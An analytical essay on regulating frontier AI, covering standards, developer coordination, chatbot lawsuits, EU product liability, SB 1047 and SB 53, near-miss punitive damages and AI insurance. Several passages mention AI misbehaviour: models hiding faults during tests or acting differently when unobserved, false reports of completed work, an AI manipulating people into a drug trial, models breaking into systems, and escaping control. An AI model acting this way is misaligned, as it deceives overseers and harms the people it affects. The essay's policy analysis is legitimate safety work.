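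The aircraft software standard DO-178 has had only a few revisions since 1982, partly because it sets objectives and lets developers choose their methods. A rule that listed particular tests for AI models would go out of date much sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A rule that makes developers state a limit and defend it could survive several generations of models, but someone would still have to gather new evidence for each generation.

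The speed of AI development also makes late criticism less useful. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. The criticism was sound, but it came three months after the report. Resident assessors could shorten the delay by reading a safety case before the company acts on it.

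### A few developers

A handful of companies is easier to inspect than the thousands that write ordinary software. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redactions mattered to its conclusions. One small team could therefore examine much of the frontier in a month, and the other three companies could learn from a flaw it found at one.

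Concentration also spreads the damage from a fault, and Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI models are about as concentrated as operating systems and cloud services. A few close rivals may also race. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants all developers to show that their safeguards work before they go beyond agreed limits, starting with a check of how well people can monitor a model. It has not said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

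Shared rules would be enough when developers gain if they all wait for safety checks but lose if they wait alone. Suppose two developers each decide whether to wait a month for checks, which would save each of them $2 billion in avoided accidents. Waiting costs each developer $1 billion in delayed sales if both do it, but $4 billion if only one does, because customers switch. A developer that waits alone loses $2 billion overall, so neither will go first. If both wait, each gains $1 billion.

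Whether two rival developers keep an agreement to wait depends on how much either could gain by cheating. If carrying on alone during its rival's delay would earn a developer only $500 million, both would prefer to wait as long as each knew the other was waiting, which inspectors could confirm. If it would earn $3 billion, both would be tempted to cheat even with inspectors present. Deterring them would then take a penalty of more than $2 billion, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million.

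Rivals who agree to wait also risk breaking competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

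Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about joint promises. A government could avoid this problem by imposing the same rule on every developer, since the developers wouldn't need to make an agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, recommends cooperation among developers, government tests before release, and government measures that change developers' incentives. OpenAI would benefit from rules that also bind its rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

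### What business buyers ask for

A business that refuses to buy an untrustworthy model needs no waiver, because it acts alone. There is little evidence that many businesses do this. The best sign of demand is that Anthropic, Amazon and Google have all obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and advertise them to customers, which they would probably not do if no customer cared. But the certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a buyer who asks only for the certificate is not asking how often the model fails.

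Contracts that promised a maximum failure rate, or customers who left after a bad outside assessment, would be much stronger evidence. As with Microsoft's web server, buyers will probably press developers hardest to fix the faults they can see. A hotel can test whether a booking assistant quotes the right price, but it has no practical way to find out whether the model behaves differently when nobody is watching. It also can't repeat its tests before an update it doesn't know is coming.

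### Telling better models from better documents

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that organisations often carry out safety procedures for their own sake. It describes AI audits and documentation as rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. Boeing also had documentation when it argued to regulators that the new system on the 737 MAX was safe because a similar one had worked on a military tanker, although the two differed in important ways.

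An evaluator could find out whether a rule changes models by running the same secret tests on every developer's models before and after the rule takes effect. Suppose a new rule covers unauthorised connections to outside computers but not false statements about completed work. If the first kind of failure falls sharply and the second doesn't, the rule probably helped. This is the same comparison as the one between drivers and the rest of the Linux kernel, and it would work even with four or five developers.

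The number of tests each model needs depends on the average failure rate p and the size of the fall d. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of significance, it is about

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, where the average rate p is 0.015 and the difference d is 0.01, the evaluator needs about 2,300 independent tests of each model. AI developers can run that many in a day. It is harder to write tests that the models don't recognise, and to persuade or force every developer to take part.

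The evaluator should test each model with and without its outside safeguards. If only the protected version improved, the rule would have produced better safeguards, which are useful but may not stop a more capable successor. Developers release new models every few months, so a trial that began in early 2027 could compare two or three generations by early 2028. At the rate METR estimates, Anthropic's models would by then have made about as much further progress as they used to make in two years.

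## Whether liability and insurance can act before serious harm

Officials can enforce a rule only if they find out a developer has broken it. Someone hurt by an AI system can sue without waiting for an inspection, and may have good reason to. Makers of ordinary software mostly escaped such lawsuits because their licences capped what they owed and most customers lost only money. Some lawsuits over AI have already got further because they concern people who died.

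### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product, and so open to product liability claims, where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. OpenAI faces a suit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. CSIS reports that a group of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI in June 2026.

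These families have two advantages over Mortenson, the builder that lost $1.95 million because of faulty software. Courts are less willing to let a company's terms limit its liability for a death than for a lost bid. The record of a conversation also shows exactly what the chatbot wrote, whereas customers can rarely reconstruct what an ordinary program did.

Such records also help in small cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars.

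US lawsuits involving generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the insurer Testudo that CSIS cites. The total includes copyright claims, so it doesn't measure injuries, but it shows that courts are hearing cases about AI much sooner than they did about ordinary software.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI announced new protections for young users within days of the Florida suit. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the 16-year-old's parents sued.

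The changes therefore came between a few days and 13 months after the first suits, but regulators and legislators were also putting pressure on the companies. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions, and legislators were proposing bans. We also can't tell how much harm the changes prevented without counts of injuries before and after them. Keeping teenagers away from a chatbot protects them but doesn't make the model safer for adults.

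### Proving that a model caused the harm

In a US civil case, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a mental health crisis strikes 10 in every 100,000 people a year, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 15. Among 20 million heavy users, 3,000 would have a crisis each year, and the chatbot would have caused 1,000 of those crises. Unless a conversation record shows something more specific, none of the 3,000 could prove that the chatbot was the likely cause, because two-thirds of them would have had a crisis anyway.

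Liability is even harder to assign when a model acts without close supervision. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. No one can sue the agents, because they aren't legal persons. The user can say that the request was lawful, and the developer can say that the agent is a general tool with many lawful uses. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) adds that the companies involved may be in different countries, which leaves it unclear whose law applies.

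Some victims won't know that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hotel's computers, the hotel may see only an ordinary break-in.

Even a claimant who can prove what caused the harm may lose under negligence law. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil explains that courts usually judge care narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that ran all the usual tests would therefore probably escape liability if a criminal got round its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier development, as they do to blasting with dynamite.

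### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes some of these obstacles. It covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, even when it is free. It exempts only free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by their updates, or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as they control the product.

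A person injured by an AI system could use the directive like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court then orders the developer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
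4. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Doing what competitors do isn't enough, so this defence is narrower than the one Hoare expected, under which a software maker who followed the state of the art would always win in court. But it could still protect AI developers from claims over the faults that worry safety researchers most, since no existing method reliably finds a fault that a model hides during tests. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it.

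Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data that they don't use for work. A hotel that loses money because its booking assistant quotes the wrong prices can't claim, and has to rely on its contract with the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous twelve months' payments, the kind of limit that defeated Mortenson. If the hotel pays OpenAI $500 a month, it can recover at most $6,000.

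The directive would probably also miss incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were still in testing and Hugging Face is a company. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, a Green member called for a liability law that covers testing and development. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had floated a similar idea after the break-in, for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

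EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. According to Reed Smith, with less than four months left before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so if their country misses the deadline, they will have to rely on older national law.

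Few people sued successfully under the directive's 1985 predecessor, and CSIS sees little reason to expect much change before the end of the decade. That may be too pessimistic about AI, because the new disclosure rules directly address the problem of hidden evidence, but the first judgments will still take years.

### Two laws that failed

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who sued for negligence by making companies disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a company's carelessness had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European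 Parliament want the proposal back, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the bill did not become law. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. If a developer's violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a later violation. For a $100 million model, the first penalty could have reached $10 million, in addition to any damages.

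Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied to models because of their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead.

While the legislature was debating SB 1047, Anthropic argued that developers should be liable only if a catastrophe happened and their safety plan had fallen short of best practice. Weil replied that best practice may not be good enough, because nobody has solved the technical problem of making these systems safe. He also pointed out that a company can't be made to pay for a catastrophe that destroys it, or that destroys the courts.

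### When the defendant can't pay

Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The company therefore bears no more than 1 per cent of the expected harm. A safeguard that cost $500 million and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but would save the company only $50 million. A company that cared only about its own losses wouldn't buy it, even if courts worked perfectly and every victim could prove the cause.

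Some developers are much richer than this. Alphabet, which owns Google, is worth well over $1 trillion. But a company's market value depends on its expected profits, which could vanish after a catastrophe, just when victims needed the money.

Defendants sometimes can't pay for much smaller harms either. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. In early December the company said a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company had other difficulties, including losing its founders to Google in 2024.

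In a US bankruptcy, the costs of the case and lenders with a claim on particular assets generally get paid before people suing for injuries. Injured people with $160 million in claims would get 20 cents on the dollar if the whole $32 million went to them, and in practice they would probably get less. Some families also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, and the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases. Victims of a small developer's model won't always have such a wealthy second company to sue.

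The problem is worse when someone misuses a model. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a terrorist group could be liable for an attack it planned with AI, but is unlikely to have assets a court can reach. The victims would then probably get nothing unless the law also holds the developer responsible.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Because nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, Weil proposes to charge developers earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates others into taking part. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk that a similar system, used somewhere else, would have caused a catastrophe.

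How well this works depends on how many near misses happen for every catastrophe. Take the $10 billion company again. If there are m near misses for each catastrophe on average, the court should charge

$1 trillion ÷ m

for each one. The table shows how much the company would expect to pay, if near misses happen at random and it can't pay out more than $10 billion in total.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Damages needed for each near miss | Company's expected payment |
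|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 100 | $10 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $8.7 billion |

The company would face most of the $10 billion expected harm if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only a tenth of it if there were ten. In the first case, the $500 million safeguard would be well worth buying. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his method fails if a danger gives no warning. This is a serious gap because a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control might never cause a near miss.

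A court would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done. Experts disagree so much about both that two juries could reach figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

US constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages can rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. If the people injured in the drug trial received $10 million, a court could seldom add more than about $100 million, which is a tenth of the smallest award in the table. A fine set by statute might avoid this limit, but legislators would have to pass it.

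Large awards for near misses could also make developers hide them. Anthropic published an account of its own models' break-ins, which other companies can learn from. Its lawyers might have advised against publication if a court could have added billions of dollars in damages for harm that could have happened but didn't. Weil's proposal would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to report incidents, with heavy penalties for hiding them.

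Weil concedes that liability has other limits. It gives a company little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can use for free, and a developer might move to a country with weaker laws. Liability law also can't hold a company responsible for releasing information that helps its rivals catch up, even if the leading companies then become less careful.

### Insurers are removing AI from their policies

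A company that might have to pay large damages will want insurance. Many ordinary business policies currently cover losses from AI only because insurers did not think to exclude them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) calls this "silent" coverage and says it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers collect no extra premium for it, so careful users of AI pay the same as careless ones.

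Insurers have begun to close this gap by withdrawing cover. US state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS, which cites an April 2026 report by The Information. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hotel that tests its AI booking assistant every week would lose the same cover as one that never tests it. Insurers may not use every exclusion they have obtained, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own.

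Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies that they would own. A captive can set money aside for a loss, but its owner still bears any loss it pays.

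Insurers fear that one fault will cause thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, and advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from failures at model suppliers. That is sensible for an insurer, but it means that the hotel's insurer would care only about how the hotel used the model and would have no reason to press for a safer frontier model.

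### The case made by people who sell AI insurance

A few insurers now offer policies written for AI. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system exceeds it. Armilla covers errors and made-up answers for up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. AIUC has also written AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and customers can have their systems audited against it. Insurers could offer better terms to customers who pass.

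In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, and Cristian Trout, who works for the company, argue that insurance can make AI safer before serious harm occurs. They say that business customers want proof that an AI product is safe, so its maker buys insurance, and the insurer then insists on safeguards. Their precedents are Underwriters' Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products, and an institute that car insurers set up in 1959 to study road safety. They say the institute contributed to a 90 per cent fall in US road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the institute didn't exist for most of that century, so the figure is weak evidence of how much it contributed.

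AIUC sells both the insurance and the technical work behind it, so it profits if companies believe this argument. So far, there is no independent evidence that its policies have reduced failures.

Schwarcz and Wolff predict that AI insurance will repeat the history of cyber insurance, in which insurers mostly priced policies by revenue and industry. They expect insurers to help AI companies avoid paying damages, by bringing in lawyers early or requiring safeguards that look good in court, without making the systems much safer. They make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

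*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers test each system and base the premium on its score, rather than wait for accident records, which go out of date as models change. This could work well for common mistakes. If a hotel's booking assistant makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 realistic tests, and each would cost $100, the expected cost is 50 cents per booking, with a 95 per cent range of about 37 to 66 cents. An insurer can easily price that, and can lower the premium if the hotel halves the error rate.

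The same method does not work for catastrophes, because 10,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the expected cost of each use could be anywhere from zero to $3 million, or more if the model can distinguish some of the tests from real use.

### Insuring against catastrophe

Trout agrees that the ordinary market won't handle catastrophic risk, but he thinks insurers could do the most good there, because a company that can't pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. He wants governments to require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single mutual insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive insurer that it alone owns.

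Such a mutual would avoid some of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. It could insist on proper inspections without losing customers to a cheaper rival, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their mistakes. The mutual would still have to estimate risks that nobody can measure well, and it could run out of money. If five developers each contributed $20 billion, it could pay for only a tenth of a $1 trillion disaster.

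Nuclear power offers a precedent for the rest. Private insurers refused to cover US reactors at a price operators could afford, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped operators' liability and backed it with government money. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed compulsory insurance for AI developers, modeled on nuclear insurance. CSIS objects that one regulator can watch about a hundred reactors in known places, while a faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. Weil opposes a liability cap because it would weaken developers' reason to prevent the largest disasters.

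### How soon either could work

Liability and insurance suit routine harms much better than catastrophic ones. The dates below are rough estimates based on how quickly companies, courts and insurers have acted so far.

| Measure | Harms it suits | How soon it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by injured people | Injuries with a clear record | Now; companies changed products within days to 13 months |
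| EU product directive | Injuries, damaged property and lost personal data | Some caution from December 2026; a measurable effect around 2030 |
| Policies priced on tests | Frequent mistakes with a known cost | 2027 to 2030 |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Catastrophes that give many warnings | Probably not before the 2030s |
| Compulsory insurance through a mutual | Catastrophes, in part | One to two years after a law passes |

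Trout and colleagues think that policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Such policies would need limits at least twenty times AIUC's present one. If Anthropic's models keep improving at the rate METR estimates, by 2030 they will have made about as much progress as they used to make in six to eight years.

Governments can act faster after a disaster. Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993, within about a year of the bomb that had driven insurers from the market, and the US Congress created a similar scheme 14 months after the attacks of September 2001. The Price-Anderson Act is the more useful precedent for AI because Congress passed it before any serious accident at an American commercial reactor. Electricity companies wanted the law because they would not build reactors without insurance. If insurers keep excluding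 AI, businesses that want to use it may press for a similar scheme. Legislators could then make outside inspection of AI developers a condition of public support.
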